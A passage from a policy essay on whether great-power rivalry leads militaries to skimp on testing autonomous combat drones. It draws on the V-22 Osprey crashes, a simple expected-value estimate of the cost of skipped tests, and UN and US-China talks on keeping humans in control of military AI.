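Turkey isn't an example either. Al-Monitor attributes the Kizilelma project largely to Turkey's wish to depend less on foreign suppliers after Western sanctions and export restrictions, including US sanctions in 2020. That motive explains why Turkey wanted its own aircraft, but wouldn't by itself justify less testing.

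Officials have cited rivals to justify moving quickly, but so far there is no documented case of competition with a rival causing an air force to relax a test of an autonomous combat aircraft. The lack of cases is stronger evidence for the United States than for China or Russia, because American auditors, reporters and members of Congress look for them. It would be stronger still if the Pentagon published the test plan for its drone wingmen.

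Rivalry could also shorten testing without weakening it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. But military budgets can grow, and fear of China could persuade Congress to pay for more test aircraft, better jamming ranges and more testers. DOT&E instead faces a proposed budget cut, though the Air Force could still expand its own test fleet.

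### Failures also cost time

Testing saves time if it prevents a failure that would have stopped the programme. Managers of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft for the US Marine Corps, had planned to test 103 flight conditions involving steep descents, but cut the number to 49 and flew only 33. In April 2000 an Osprey descended too fast during an exercise in Arizona, lost lift and crashed, killing 19 Marines. After a second fatal crash that December, caused by a different fault, the aircraft stayed on the ground for 17 months. The Marines had hoped to have it operational in 2001 but did not declare it so until 2007. Money and schedule drove the cuts, not a foreign rival, but skipping tests to keep up with a rival would have the same effect.

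Whether skipping tests saves time depends on how long a failure would delay the aircraft. Suppose skipping them brings fielding forward by 12 months but adds a 20% chance of a serious failure. If the failure grounds the aircraft for 17 months, the average loss is 3.4 months, which is less than the time saved, but if it delays the aircraft by six years, the average loss is 14.4 months, which is more. The crash of an uncrewed YFQ-42A in the desert stopped flights for only 44 days. A collision that killed an F-22 pilot would probably cause a delay much closer to that in the Osprey case.

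Friendly fire would be worse because it would damage trust as well as equipment. Pilots who don't trust the drones can keep them far away, give them only trivial tasks or leave them at the base. In the two-player example, if distrust led commanders to use the aircraft half as much, the lead would be worth 5 instead of 10. The average loss from the risk would still be 8, so full testing would be the better choice.

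The S-70 also shows that an enemy can recover sensors, coatings and perhaps software from a drone that fails over its territory. That loss is most serious for the most advanced aircraft, which officials are also most eager to field.

I find this reply convincing for peacetime, but much less so for a country that is losing a war. People who expect to be defeated within a year may care little that a programme will be in trouble in three years.

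### Talks on human control

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so Russia or any other member can block a treaty there. The General Assembly can vote by majority, but its resolutions aren't binding. In 2023 its disarmament committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with the United States in favour, Russia against and China abstaining, Breaking Defense reports. Two years later the United States voted against a similar resolution. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but none is in force.

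Other agreements have concentrated on nuclear weapons. A summit in Seoul in September 2024 adopted a blueprint on military AI that called for human control over nuclear weapons. The blueprint was not binding and China did not sign it, according to Fortune (2024). Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed two months later that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limits a drone wingman's use of conventional missiles.

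The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 came closer, but the two governments gave different accounts of them. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), China's official summary said that AI should be "always under human control", without singling out weapons, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, but his statements don't match. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Read strictly, that would forbid a drone from selecting its own target when its link is jammed. He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a general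 to order 50 drones to take off and attack whatever they found.

AsiaOne reports that Bessent described the agreement in a CNBC interview after he returned from Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Thorbecke calls Bessent's version the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation, which seems fair.

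Even a clear promise would be hard to check, because on the first day of a war an air force could change the setting that makes its drones wait for permission. Human control also doesn't guarantee good decisions, as the Patriot crews showed in 2003 and as Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Nobody in Shenzhen is reported to have promised anything about testing.

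Thorbecke puts more hope in self-interest. She points out that the Chinese government is preoccupied with control and has little reason to tolerate machines that escape it. Its AI safety framework of September 2026 added loss of control as a risk. If Chinese generals share that caution, American officials may be wrong to expect them to race to field untested aircraft.

Sharing information about accidents might do more for testing than a promise about who fires. At an earlier meeting in September 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the two air forces used it to report crashes and lost links, each would have better evidence of whether the other was taking its time with testing. Both would have reasons to hide their worst accidents, but crashes are harder to hide than code, particularly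 if the wreckage lands in another country.
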